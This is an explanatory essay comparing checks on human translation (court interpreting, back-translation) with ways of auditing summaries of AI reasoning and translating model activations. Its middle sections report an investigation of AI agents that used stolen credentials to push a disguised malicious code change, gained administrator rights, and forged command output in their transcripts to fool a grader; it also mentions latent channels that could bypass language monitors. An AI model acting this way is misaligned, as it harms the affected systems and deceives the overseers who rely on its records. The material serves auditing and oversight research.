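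A model questioned about an old summary is in a worse position than most of these witnesses, because it normally has no memory of the source unless somebody supplies the text again. If it answers that the summary was accurate, that answer is about as reliable as the testimony of the 41%.

### What a listener can tell without the language

People who don't know the language can still watch for signs of trouble. Ito (2016), in *Who Is the Declarant of the English Translation*, measured how much such signs reveal. Ito is Tamura's legal surname, so one researcher did both studies. Ito used a recording of a 2008 Toronto police interview with an Afghan immigrant accused of killing his wife. The suspect spoke Dari and answered through an interpreter. Ito knows no Dari and first studied the recording as the officer would have heard it.

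Most of the signs were good. Longer statements tended to get longer renditions, with a correlation of 0.81 for the officer's words and 0.67 for the suspect's (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The interpreter started translating after about half a second on average, which suggests fluency. In 69% of the 257 exchanges that the officer began, he heard an English answer to what he had just said, so he could judge whether it made sense. In most of the others he heard none and had to assume that the suspect had understood.

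In about a tenth of the exchanges, the interpreter and the suspect talked to each other in Dari before the interpreter reported back in English. In one case, 36 seconds of Dari were followed by seven seconds of English about a meal. Ito counted 36 of these side conversations, and the interpreter explained or apologized for only 10 of them. An officer could reasonably have wondered whether the interpreter was coaching the suspect.

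To find out, Ito hired another interpreter for a full check translation, which took 22 hours for about half an hour of Dari speech. There was no Dari–English interpreter in the Tokyo area, where Ito lives, so the check interpreter translated into Japanese and Ito translated the Japanese into English. That took at least another 22 hours.

In Ito's judgment, the detours were harmless, because the interpreter was clarifying the suspect's answers or explaining the officer's questions again. All 251 renditions of the officer's English were accurate, as were 274 of the 304 renditions from Dari into English (90%). Half of the 30 errors were omissions. The interpreter did worst during the police caution, when the officer was explaining the suspect's rights and the suspect kept asking for his lawyer. Only 32 of the 39 renditions into English (82%) were accurate there. This was also the part where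 the officer most often went without an English answer, so the outward signs were of some use, but he could not have learned from them what he was missing.

The check translation also explained why the officer was confused at one point in the interview. The suspect said, in the interpreter's English, that "you" had told him not to talk without his lawyer, but the officer had not said this. The suspect meant the interpreter and a duty lawyer, who had both been on a telephone call with him before the interview. He said "you" 16 times in the recording and never meant the officer. A count of errors would not reveal this confusion, because the interpreter had translated the word correctly.

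This evidence comes from one interview, and the person judging the accuracy of the Dari could not understand it without help. A check translation is also a translation, and two translators can disagree about the same recording, but at least there is a recording to check their versions against. In this case the recording broke down after 77 minutes of an interview that lasted more than three hours, and the suspect confessed in the unrecorded part. The police then asked the interpreter to write down what he remembered and to testify, so the court had to rely on his memory for the confession.

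Customers of AI companies can look for similar outward signs by comparing the number of reasoning tokens on their bill with the length of the summary. They learn less from this than Ito did, since a two-line summary of 20,000 tokens may be excellent, and only somebody who has those tokens can check.

### Who holds the AI record

A full audit of an AI agent's work needs its raw reasoning, the messages it exchanged with other agents, and its tool logs, which record the commands it ran and their results. Customers may have the messages and tool logs if the agent ran on their own systems. But when a provider hides the raw reasoning, only the provider has the complete source, so customers cannot keep a copy or hire someone to check the summary against it later.

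Outsiders can then read the source only on terms that the company accepts. Davies and Bearman's pilot, mentioned earlier, is one example. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows in more detail what access can involve. On July 29, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents had tried to conceal what they did. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and could not search its systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report.

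Checking also requires that the record still exist when someone needs it, and here some of it did not. In June, agents left each other messages on an earlier board. On July 6, while dealing with a security problem, OpenAI replaced the system that hosted the board, and this erased the messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. In the later transcripts, resets of the agents' working environments had deleted some recent activity, and individual actions had no timestamps.

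The investigators could not question the main model involved either. It was an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. That may have been a sensible precaution, but nobody could then rerun the model to see whether it would behave the same way again, so the investigators had only the transcripts to work from.

### Summaries that must quote their source

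A provider that won't release a whole source might still let a program check the summary against it. The summarizer must attach an exact quotation to each claim, and the program rejects the summary if any quotation is missing from the source. This check takes little compute and needs no second model, and readers see only the quoted passages of the source.

The program will catch made-up quotations, but it will miss several other faults. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning, "I skipped the tests because they kept failing. I can't promise that the fix works." The table shows how the program handles four possible summaries of this passage.

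| Summary | Quotation offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests. | "All tests passed." | Rejected, because the source has no such words |
| The agent could not promise success. | "I can't promise that the fix works." | Accepted, although the skipped tests are missing |
| The agent was confident. | "the fix works" | Accepted, although the agent was not confident |
| The tests were too slow to run. | "I skipped the tests" | Accepted, although the reason is wrong |

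Under this scheme, a claim counts towards precision only if it has a matching quotation and the quotation supports it. The scheme doesn't measure recall, so a summary with one genuine quotation gets a perfect score however much it leaves out.

Two easy changes would help. Requiring the summarizer to quote whole sentences would stop it from cutting "the fix works" out of a sentence that expresses doubt, and printing the sentences before and after each quotation would reveal more misleading cuts like this. But somebody still has to judge what the words mean. In the drug case, an exact quotation of *diez kilos* would have matched the tape, and the court would still have convicted the man.

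Quotations are even less help with negative claims. No passage can prove a summary's claim that the agent never tried to hide anything, so the checker has to search the entire source for a counterexample. METR faced this problem when it asked whether any agent had thought of alerting a human. A model searched all the transcripts and returned 10 passages. Between three and six were real examples, though none of those agents alerted anyone. People could check the 10 passages for mistakes but could not read everything the model had left out, so they knew its precision much better than its recall.

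### Six days with OpenAI's records

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They planned one two-day visit but made three visits, because each time they found they needed more of the record.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Estimated coverage |
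|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Not yet known |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Put back together, they came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The transcripts contained the agents' raw reasoning as well as their actions, and many were millions of tokens long.

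To estimate coverage, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. During the second visit, 15 of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter. Most of the relevant agents were therefore missing from the transcripts. OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, but for the third visit it supplied every transcript from the period that mentioned the board's address. A model then found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. The investigators could measure how many transcripts were missing only because the board was a separate record of the same events.

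The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This OpenAI model also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so some of the transcripts it read came from the same model. It read all the transcripts 12 times, looking each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. It gave each relevant passage an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the top-rated passages, along with random samples of the rest, and wrote reports. These reports came to well over a thousand pages, so the summaries that the investigators needed to check were themselves too long to read comfortably.

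The investigators read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts, though the model had usually selected those parts. They tested some results thoroughly. For example, they used clues in the transcripts to estimate when each action had happened, and tested this method on about 139,000 known times that they had hidden from it. The median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions for comparison. These tests were possible because a right answer existed, but there was none for whether a summary of an agent's motives was fair, and the investigators admit that they often had to defer to the model.

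The investigators caught the model making mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which they did not notice for some time, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The most instructive error was in its account of an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, under the label "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The account did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second look, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the other agents had approved it. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Neither copy had lied outright, and a program that checked quotations would not have detected a problem.

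The investigators also say they cannot rule out that the model deliberately misled them. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but say they could not have done the work in the time they had without the model. Both statements are believable, so the report's counts and timelines deserve more confidence than its descriptions of what the agents were thinking.

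Readers of the published report see less of the original reasoning. The private version for OpenAI had more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in public, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, marking them with curly brackets and noting where they were unsure what the original meant. OpenAI also removed some figures and details about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators say the text points out every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings. Readers have to take most of this on trust, though they can tell which passages are quoted and which are paraphrased.

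### When the record itself is false

On the third visit, the investigators found that some of the transcripts recorded things that had not happened. The agents had been working on a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in, but they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to make the transcripts show a proper break-in. OpenAI wasn't actually using a grader that read transcripts.

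By July 9, agents had learned to add forged text to the output of their own commands. Two days later they could replace the output completely, and then run a different command from the one in the transcript. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found forged entries of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the forgeries they found were small and obvious experiments, not transcripts that were false from beginning to end. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the model searching for forgeries missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

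A transcript like this can be complete, with every command the agent appeared to give and every result that came back. OpenAI confirmed that it had removed nothing. Yet someone reading a faithful summary of it, with exact quotations, would still believe that a command had run when it had not. Courts face the same danger with recordings, so Ito wants the expert who checks a translation to be able to testify that the copy has no missing sections and came through a proper chain of custody, an unbroken account of who has held it.

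The agents' reasoning revealed the forgeries. They forged the results of commands but made no apparent attempt to falsify their thoughts, and one wrote excitedly that the fake output had replaced the real one. The transcript also showed the steps they took to prepare a forgery. The forgeries would have been harder to recognize from the tool logs alone, which is a good reason to keep the reasoning and the logs together. But the reasoning only helps if the agent writes down what it is doing. METR accepts that a successful forgery on a larger scale might leave no trace in the transcript. It doubts that one occurred, mainly because it found no attempts that were more sophisticated than the crude tests but still short of a perfect deception.

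Records from other sources offer better protection. The message board helped to show what was missing from the transcripts, and the investigators relied on Hugging Face's own account of the break-in for technical details. The copy of the board could also have been altered, because OpenAI made it on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. The investigators saw no sign that any agent had successfully edited or deleted a message, and they think it unlikely that changes affected the copy much, but they could not rule this out.

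A company can guard against later editing by promptly copying its logs to a system the agents cannot reach. That would not have stopped these forgeries, because the output was already false when it was logged. To catch them, the company would also need to use software outside the agent's control to record which commands the machine actually ran, and compare that record with the logs.

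## Back-translation of written texts

When a hospital orders a Vietnamese version of its consent form, its staff can read the English original but not the translation. Back-translation gives them a second English text, made from the Vietnamese, to compare with the original.

The psychologist Richard Brislin popularized the method. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), he tested it with 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who together spoke ten languages besides English. Coulthard (2013) describes the procedure in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*. One person translates the text, and another translates the result back without seeing the original. People who know only the original language then compare the two versions and write down every difference that could change the meaning. If they find any,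 the translators discuss them and revise the text, and new translators repeat the process. The researchers may also reword the original if part of it cannot be translated. Once no such differences remain, they test the translation on speakers of the target language.

Back-translation can take a long time. To translate one 33-item personality questionnaire into Chamorro, a language of Guam, Brislin needed six translators, three rounds and more than 200 hours of work. A trial with ten students, who heard the questionnaire on tape, still revealed problems that comparing the back-translation with the original had missed.

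Back-translation is now nearly standard for health questionnaires, and guidelines such as *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993) recommend it. Questionnaires suit the method because they are short and researchers can often change the original wording. Hospitals and drug companies also use it for consent forms, and businesses sometimes use it for contracts.

Courts seldom rely on back-translation. A party that submits a foreign-language document usually attaches a translation and the translator's signed statement that it is accurate. An opponent who disagrees can commission a new translation from the original. The corrections described earlier also began with the original recording. In the drug case this was essential, because a back-translator given "ten kilograms" could easily have written *diez kilos*, which would have matched the tape and hidden the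 error.

### What a matching back-translation can hide

The drug case illustrates the first of three problems Brislin identified, in which both translators treat two words as equivalent when they are not. Brislin's example was *amigo* and "friend". Translators habitually translate each word as the other, so the back-translation matches the original even where the words imply different degrees of closeness.

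A skilled back-translator can also repair a bad translation. For example, they can often guess what a garbled sentence about taking tablets was meant to say and write it in good English. Brislin suspected that this was why the comparison had missed problems that the student trial exposed.

Finally, back-translation favours literal wording. Suppose a translator renders "I feel blue" word for word in a language where blue has nothing to do with sadness. The back-translator restores "I feel blue", so the comparison doesn't reveal the error, and the questionnaire goes out with a question about colour. A translator who expects a back-translation therefore has a reason to stay close to the original's words, even when another phrase would be clearer.

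Back-translation can also raise false alarms. In Brislin's study, bilingual raters who checked translations directly found the fewest errors in one Palauan translation, but its back-translation was very poor because of the second translator's mistakes.

In Brislin's study, two raters counted meaning errors in 90 back-translated essays. Their totals agreed closely, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.93 depending on the essay, but they agreed less on which passages were wrong. The other rater found between 51% and 64% of the errors that the stricter rater found.

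Brislin also compared back-translation with more direct checks. The number of errors in the back-translation correlated at 0.58 with the number that bilingual raters found by comparing the translation with the source. But it was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with the number of mistakes readers made when answering questions about the translation. The questions may have been too easy to separate good translations from bad, since most readers made two mistakes or fewer. Even so, a clean back-translation is only moderate evidence of a good translation.

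Coulthard, a medical translator, argues that expert translators make back-translation unnecessary. In one demonstration, two experts translated a questionnaire and discussed the difficulties. A back-translation of an early draft found no new problems and missed many that the experts had discussed. A second demonstration failed because one of the translators was not good enough. Coulthard takes this as further proof that expertise is essential, but it also shows why people want a check, since a client who can't read the translation may not know whether the translator is good enough.

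### Machine translation in an emergency department

Doctors sometimes use Google Translate for the instructions that patients take home, and many check the result by translating it back. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested whether this helps. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. They asked the physicians whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese.

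They first did this without help. Then 35 of them saw Google's back-translation of each sentence, and the other 30 saw an automatic quality rating. The rating came from a model that estimates how well a translation preserves meaning, and had three levels, from "consistent" to "misses significant parts". Three bilingual physicians had already judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and nine at least moderately dangerous.

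The table shows how often physicians made the right decision about some of the faulty translations.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk to the patient | With back-translation | With quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons had drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
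| Avoiding aspirin and similar painkillers | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation was clearly better than the rating model at exposing dangerous errors. The model had placed two of the nine dangerous translations in its best category, so physicians who trusted its ratings would miss some.

However, back-translation did not improve the physicians' decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues used a score that rewards confident correct decisions and penalizes confident mistakes. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality rating, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw the rating did better on good translations. One possible explanation is that two passes through Google Translate made even good translations look odd, so the physicians became suspicious of everything. This suspicion may be acceptable in a hospital if it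 helps catch a wrong dose, provided that an interpreter is available for the rejected sentences.

Back-translation does not always make people more careful. Mehandru and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which people used machine translation to book a hotel room. Seeing a back-translation made them much more confident but did not improve the translations. The physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' own study were given a deliberately error-prone set of sentences, so they saw more reasons for doubt than most users would.

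### Asking questions of both texts

A back-translation can resemble the source and still differ from it on an important point. *AskQE* (2025) therefore replaces the general comparison with questions. A model lists the facts that follow from a source sentence and writes questions about them. It answers each question once from the source and once from the back-translation, and different answers signal a possible error. If the source is "Take two tablets a day with food" and the back-translation is "Take two tablets a day", the answers to "How many tablets?" match, but the answers to "What should the patient take them with?" differ.

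Questions based on a summary can reveal additions, because the source will not support the answers. Finding omissions requires questions based on the source, since someone who reads only the summary cannot ask about a fact it leaves out. A thorough check uses both sets of questions, which roughly correspond to precision and recall.

The method can fail if the model leaves out the question that matters or answers from general knowledge when the text has no answer. A back-translator who repairs an error still hides it. Summaries of AI reasoning avoid this last problem if they are in a language the questioner knows, because the model can answer directly from the summary.

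### Expanding a summary back into reasoning

The closest equivalent of back-translation for a summary is to have a second model expand it into full reasoning. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) prompts a Qwen3 model to condense a paragraph of its reasoning to the key information needed to reconstruct it, and later to expand a summary into a full paragraph. The researchers did this to edit the model's reasoning, not to check the summaries. When expanding a summary, the model could also see the original question and the steps it had already expanded, so it could have used these to fill gaps in the summary.

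Suppose a coding agent's reasoning includes "The test server is down, so I couldn't run the tests. The change to the date code looks right." The summary reads "Corrected the date code and verified the result." A second model, which sees only the summary, expands it to "The bug is in how the code handles leap years, so I'll correct that. Now I'll run the tests. They all pass, so the fix works."

A reader who sees only the expansion will probably trust the agent more, because the story is more detailed and still plausible. A general comparison with the source might not reveal the error, because both texts describe an agent that changes some date code and is satisfied with it. The error becomes obvious only when someone checks each claim.

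| Claim in the expansion | What the source contains | Origin of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the date code | The same claim | None |
| The bug involved leap years | Nothing about leap years | The expansion |
| The agent ran the tests | The agent could not run them | "Verified" in the summary |
| The tests passed | There were no results | "Verified" in the summary |
| The fix works | The change "looks right" | "Verified" in the summary |

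The last column requires judgment. The second model invented the leap years, so blaming the summarizer for them would be unfair, like blaming Brislin's Palauan translator for a bad back-translation. The second model also partly invented the tests, but the summary led it to do so.

Anyone who can fill in this table has the source and could check the summary faster by comparing the two directly. Translators' clients need back-translation because they can't read the translation. Readers of an AI summary can usually read it but don't have the source, so expanding the summary doesn't help them.

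Back-translation can still help a provider or auditor who has the source, because it shows how readers are likely to understand a vague word. For example, a summary might say that a coding agent "verified" its work, which could mean only that the agent reread its code. If a model expands the summary 50 times and 45 of the versions say that tests passed, people who read the summary will probably think so too. The auditor should also have the model write 50 versions from the task description alone. If 40 of those also say that tests passed, the first result mainly reflects what the model expects coding agents to do.

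### Continuing from the summary

Brislin put most weight on whether people could use a translation. In one test, 30 people followed instructions for making a picture from pieces of blue and green paper. Half read the instructions in English and half in one of three Micronesian languages, Chamorro, Palauan or Kusaien. Palauan has one word for both colours, which should have made mistakes more likely. The 30 people made five errors out of a possible 240, and those reading translations did no worse than those reading English.

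Summaries of reasoning allow a similar test. Give a fresh copy of the model only the summary, let it carry on with the task, and see whether it does what it would have done with the full reasoning. Let p(y|R) be the probability that the model writes the continuation y after the full reasoning R, and p(y|S) the probability that it does so after the summary S. The loss from summarizing is the average of

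log₂ p(y|R) − log₂ p(y|S)

over continuations that the model writes from the full reasoning. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the summary leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

In the example of the broken test server, suppose we record only whether the agent next tries to run the tests. With its full reasoning, it tries 90% of the time. With a summary that mentions the broken server, it tries 80% of the time, a loss of about 0.05 bits. With the summary that claims the result was verified, it tries 5% of the time, a loss of about 3.4 bits.

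Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, trained summarizers with a version of this measure. They wanted to help small models solve long problems, because these models reason badly when their working text gets too long. After about every 4,096 tokens, a separate model condenses the reasoning into at most 512 tokens, and the solver (the model working on the problem) continues from that summary and the last 128 tokens of the original text. Training did not require correct answers, because a summary earned a higher reward if it made the continuations that the solver had written from the full reasoning more likely.

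A plain average favoured copying the end of the reasoning, because the next few words depend mostly on the few just before them. Cao and Xie therefore gave more weight to places where the ending alone was not enough to predict what came next.

They then compared untrained and trained summarizers on 512 stretches of reasoning for each kind of task. Source-item recall measures recall of facts such as numbers, positions and moves. The bad-item rate is the share of the summary's facts that are missing from the reasoning or contradict it. Continuation overlap is the share of four-word sequences in the solver's new text that also occur in continuations from the full reasoning. Each cell gives the figure for the untrained summarizer, then the trained one.

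| Task | Source-item recall | Bad-item rate | Continuation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, larger solver | 22%, 27% | 29.5%, 6.8% | 18%, 21% |
| Mathematics, smaller solver | 23%, 24% | 31.6%, 15.5% | 25%, 26% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 23%, 38% | 20.7%, 6.7% | 14%, 19% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 53%, 59% | 3.3%, 0.9% | 19%, 25% |
| Futoshiki (number grids) | 33%, 57% | 12.3%, 2.4% | 22%, 27% |

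The untrained summarizers were told not to add anything or continue the work, yet nearly a third of the facts in their mathematics summaries were bad. Training sharply reduced this share without anyone labelling the errors. The summarizers had at most 4 billion parameters, so these rates probably do not apply to the summarizers of large providers. The measures would also miss a dropped "probably", because they rely on fixed rules that extract only certain kinds of facts.

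The overlap figures look low partly because the model rarely writes the same thing twice. Even new continuations from the full reasoning shared only 40% to 61% of their four-word sequences with the earlier ones. The trained summaries still scored well below that.

In one example, a solver needed the centres of four circles and had found three when its reasoning was cut off partway through an equation for the fourth. The untrained summarizer reported all four, inventing a fourth centre identical to the third. The solver used this result and reached a wrong answer after 22,410 tokens. The trained summarizer recorded that the fourth centre was unfinished, and the solver reached the correct answer after 8,064 tokens. Cao and Xie chose the example from problems where training had clearly helped, so it is not typical.

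A capable solver can also succeed despite a bad summary. With a budget of about 32,000 tokens, the larger solver's accuracy on the mathematics problems was 1.6 percentage points higher with trained summaries than with untrained ones, but the difference disappeared at about 128,000 tokens. Cao and Xie suggest that the solver used the extra tokens to work out again what the untrained summaries had lost. As with Brislin's skilled back-translator, success is weaker evidence about the summary when the solver has more room to recover lost information.

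Continuation tests have a more serious flaw, which the advantage measure described earlier shares. They don't detect the loss of facts that don't affect what the model does next. An agent may write much the same release note whether or not it remembers that the code's tests never ran. It would be better to ask the fresh model the manager's own questions and compare its answers with those it gives when shown the full reasoning.

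### Predicting the answer

A simpler test is whether a reader can predict the final answer from the reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) used this test to measure how legible a model's reasoning was. Other models read its reasoning on a school mathematics problem, without the problem and with the end cut off, and tried to predict the answer. The same test works for a summary. If readers of the full reasoning can predict the answer and readers of the summary cannot, the summary has left out something useful.

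Text can help a model for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) asked whether parts of a model's reasoning contribute information about the answer beyond the effects of length and style. A fair test of a summary therefore needs a control, such as an equally long summary of a different problem.

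A bigger difficulty is that a conclusion is often enough to predict an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gave models different parts of their own reasoning on questions that require several facts. With only the last line, the models scored within 2 percentage points of their score with the full reasoning. Without that line, their scores fell by 2.9 to 8.5 points. A one-line summary that states the answer could therefore pass a prediction test while omitting the entire argument.

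One remedy is to have readers predict whether the answer is correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) report in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that Algaba and colleagues (2026) did this with summaries and with fuller reasoning. How much either helped depended heavily on whether the reader could see the original prompt and on how capable the reader was, so a provider could not measure a summary's value once and publish a single figure. Yeadon and colleagues also warn that readers may guess that hard questions have wrong answers, which they can do without the reasoning or the summary.

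In their own experiment, seven models checked 82 physics solutions that contained errors and ended in wrong answers. The share of solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower when the researchers falsely told them those answers were correct than when they had the true answers. A confident conclusion in a summary may mislead a model just as easily.

People can take such tests too. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 participants solved ten problems like those in the American law school admission test, with help from a language model. Some saw only the model's answer, some its full reasoning, and some a summary alongside the answer. The summaries increased people's trust, but those who saw them did no better than those who saw only the answer. The experiment did not test whether the summaries were accurate, but it shows that readers' trust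 is a poor measure of whether a summary has helped them.

### Statements in formal mathematics

Formal mathematics allows a much stricter comparison, because in a proof language such as Lean every statement has an exact meaning and a program checks each step of a proof. A model can translate a Lean statement into English, and a second model that sees only the English can translate it back into Lean. The checker then tries to prove that each Lean statement follows from the other, instead of asking someone whether the two look alike.

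This allows for harmless differences in wording. One statement might define an even number as twice some whole number, and the other as a number that leaves no remainder when divided by two. A short proof shows that the two definitions are equivalent.

Back-translation can also expose a mistranslation that is hard to notice in English. For example, a formal statement in Lean might say that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n. Lean's natural numbers start at zero and its subtraction on them stops there, so 0 − 1 is 0 and the statement is false when n is zero. The English version might be "If you subtract one from a whole number and then add one, you get the original number." A second model could reasonably translate this back as a statement about integers, where 0 − 1 is −1 and the statement is true. Lean can prove the integer statement and disprove the original, so the two cannot be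 equivalent.

The checker has to restrict what counts as a proof of equivalence. In ordinary logic, any two provable statements are equivalent, even if one is about prime numbers and the other about triangles. The proof must therefore turn one statement into the other without proving each separately. A rule this strict will reject some good translations, and no program can settle every case.

Even a successful proof compares only the two formal statements, not the English between them. If the second model also assumes that the English refers to Lean's natural numbers, it will return the original statement exactly, and the check will pass even though most readers of the English would believe a claim that is false in the original.

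## Translating signals that are not in human language

A program can compare two Lean statements because Lean's designers defined what every statement means. A language model's activations are lists of numbers that nobody assigned meanings to. They took on whatever roles made the model better at its training task. Some AI agents also send each other messages in this form.

Nobody can read a model's activations, so a second speaker can't check an English translation of them the way one could check a court's Spanish interpreter. No collection of activations comes with agreed English translations either. Researchers can't calculate precision or recall for a source that nobody can read, so they have had to find other evidence that a translation is right.

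### Comparing what listeners believe

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) made an early proposal in *Translating Neuralese*. They studied small neural networks that played games in pairs and developed their own signals during training. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding, and each sends the other a list of 64 numbers at every step. Nobody could tell by looking at the numbers whether the cars were reporting their exact positions or only announcing when they entered and left the intersection.

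Recording what people say in the same situations would not solve this, because people and networks may choose to mention different things. Andreas and colleagues instead proposed that two messages mean the same if they give a listener the same beliefs about the world. Let a be the speaker's situation, b what the listener can see, and z the message. The listener's belief is the probability p(a|z,b) of each possible situation. The score of an English phrase z′ as a translation of z is

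q(z,z′) = average of D( p(a|z,b) ‖ p(a|z′,b) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used earlier to compare continuations, and the average covers the situations in which speakers would use these messages. A score of zero means that the beliefs are identical.

Suppose one car's message leaves another car 90% sure that the sender is about to enter the intersection. The phrase "going in" would leave a listener 80% sure, and "all clear" would leave a listener 20% sure. With natural logarithms, the score for "going in" is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. "All clear" scores about 1.15. "Going in" is the better translation because its score is lower.

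A translator could aim to produce the right action instead of the right belief, but this can require a lie. In one example from the paper, a speaker sees a hexagon and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size. The listener's language has only two words for the number of sides, "few" and "many". "Many" is closer to the truth, but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever. Andreas and colleagues chose accurate beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as cooperate with them. They also proved a limit on how much reward this choice can lose. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the translation's score is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) of the average reward. For "going in" this limit is about 0.27, which is loose even for a good translation.

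In the driving game, the translations came from messages people had sent while playing it. A simple model of a human listener then had to guess which of two situations a message came from. It was right 57% of the time with belief-based translations of the networks' messages and 45% of the time with the conventional method, which picks the phrase people most often use in the same situations. Random guessing would give 50%, and the listener scored 77% on messages people had written. The belief-based method did better in simpler games about colours and birds.

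To calculate q, the researchers needed to know which situations were possible and how likely a speaker was to send each message in each one. That is manageable for two cars at an intersection, but a language model's activations could be about almost anything.

### Messages between language models

Language-model agents normally send each other text, which is slow because the sender has to write it token by token. Researchers are therefore building latent channels, in which a model instead sends some of its internal numbers, often its cache (the stored record of what it has processed so far). *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) describes an early version that was 8.5 times as fast as text. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), another latent channel beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair when the receiver lacked the sender's context. But the evidence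 is mixed. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which a latent channel matched text but never beat it.

People cannot read these messages without further tools. According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), researchers have mostly settled on text where people need to oversee the agents, and on latent channels for intermediate signals between agents. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) acknowledges that such a channel could in theory help agents bypass safety mechanisms that monitor language. Investigators may also want to read the intermediate signals, as they did in the Hugging Face case.

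Before translating a latent message, it makes sense to check whether the receiver uses its content. Zhang and Emu (2026) tested this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* by swapping messages. An agent working on a mathematics problem received no message, another agent's message about the same problem, or a message about a different problem from the same test. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no message.

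| Test and model | Message about a different problem | Extra effect of the right message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Qwen3-4B | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| MATH-500 (harder problems), Qwen3-4B | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |

On the harder problems, more than half of the improvement remained when the message was about something else. Even an accurate English translation of what the sender had worked out would not explain that part. On the school problems, the smaller model's total is close to zero only because two larger effects nearly cancel out. The GSM8K figures come from only 100 problems for the smaller model and 60 for the larger one.

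*Draft-KV* (2026) instead trains models to reconstruct text from the messages before using them for a task. The aim is to make the messages useful to the receiving model, but this training might also make them easier for people to check.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) presents a method for translating a model's activations, which are lists of numbers, into English. An autoencoder compresses something and then rebuilds it, and here the compressed form is a few short passages of text. The paper explains that researchers can't check a description directly because they don't know what the activation encodes. Instead, as in back-translation, they check whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

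*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into text and back. The researchers run text through the model they want to study and record its activation at one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe the activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of a word. It writes four or five snippets of text. Another copy, the reconstructor, runs only up to the layer where the researchers recorded the activation. It reads the description and estimates the original activation.

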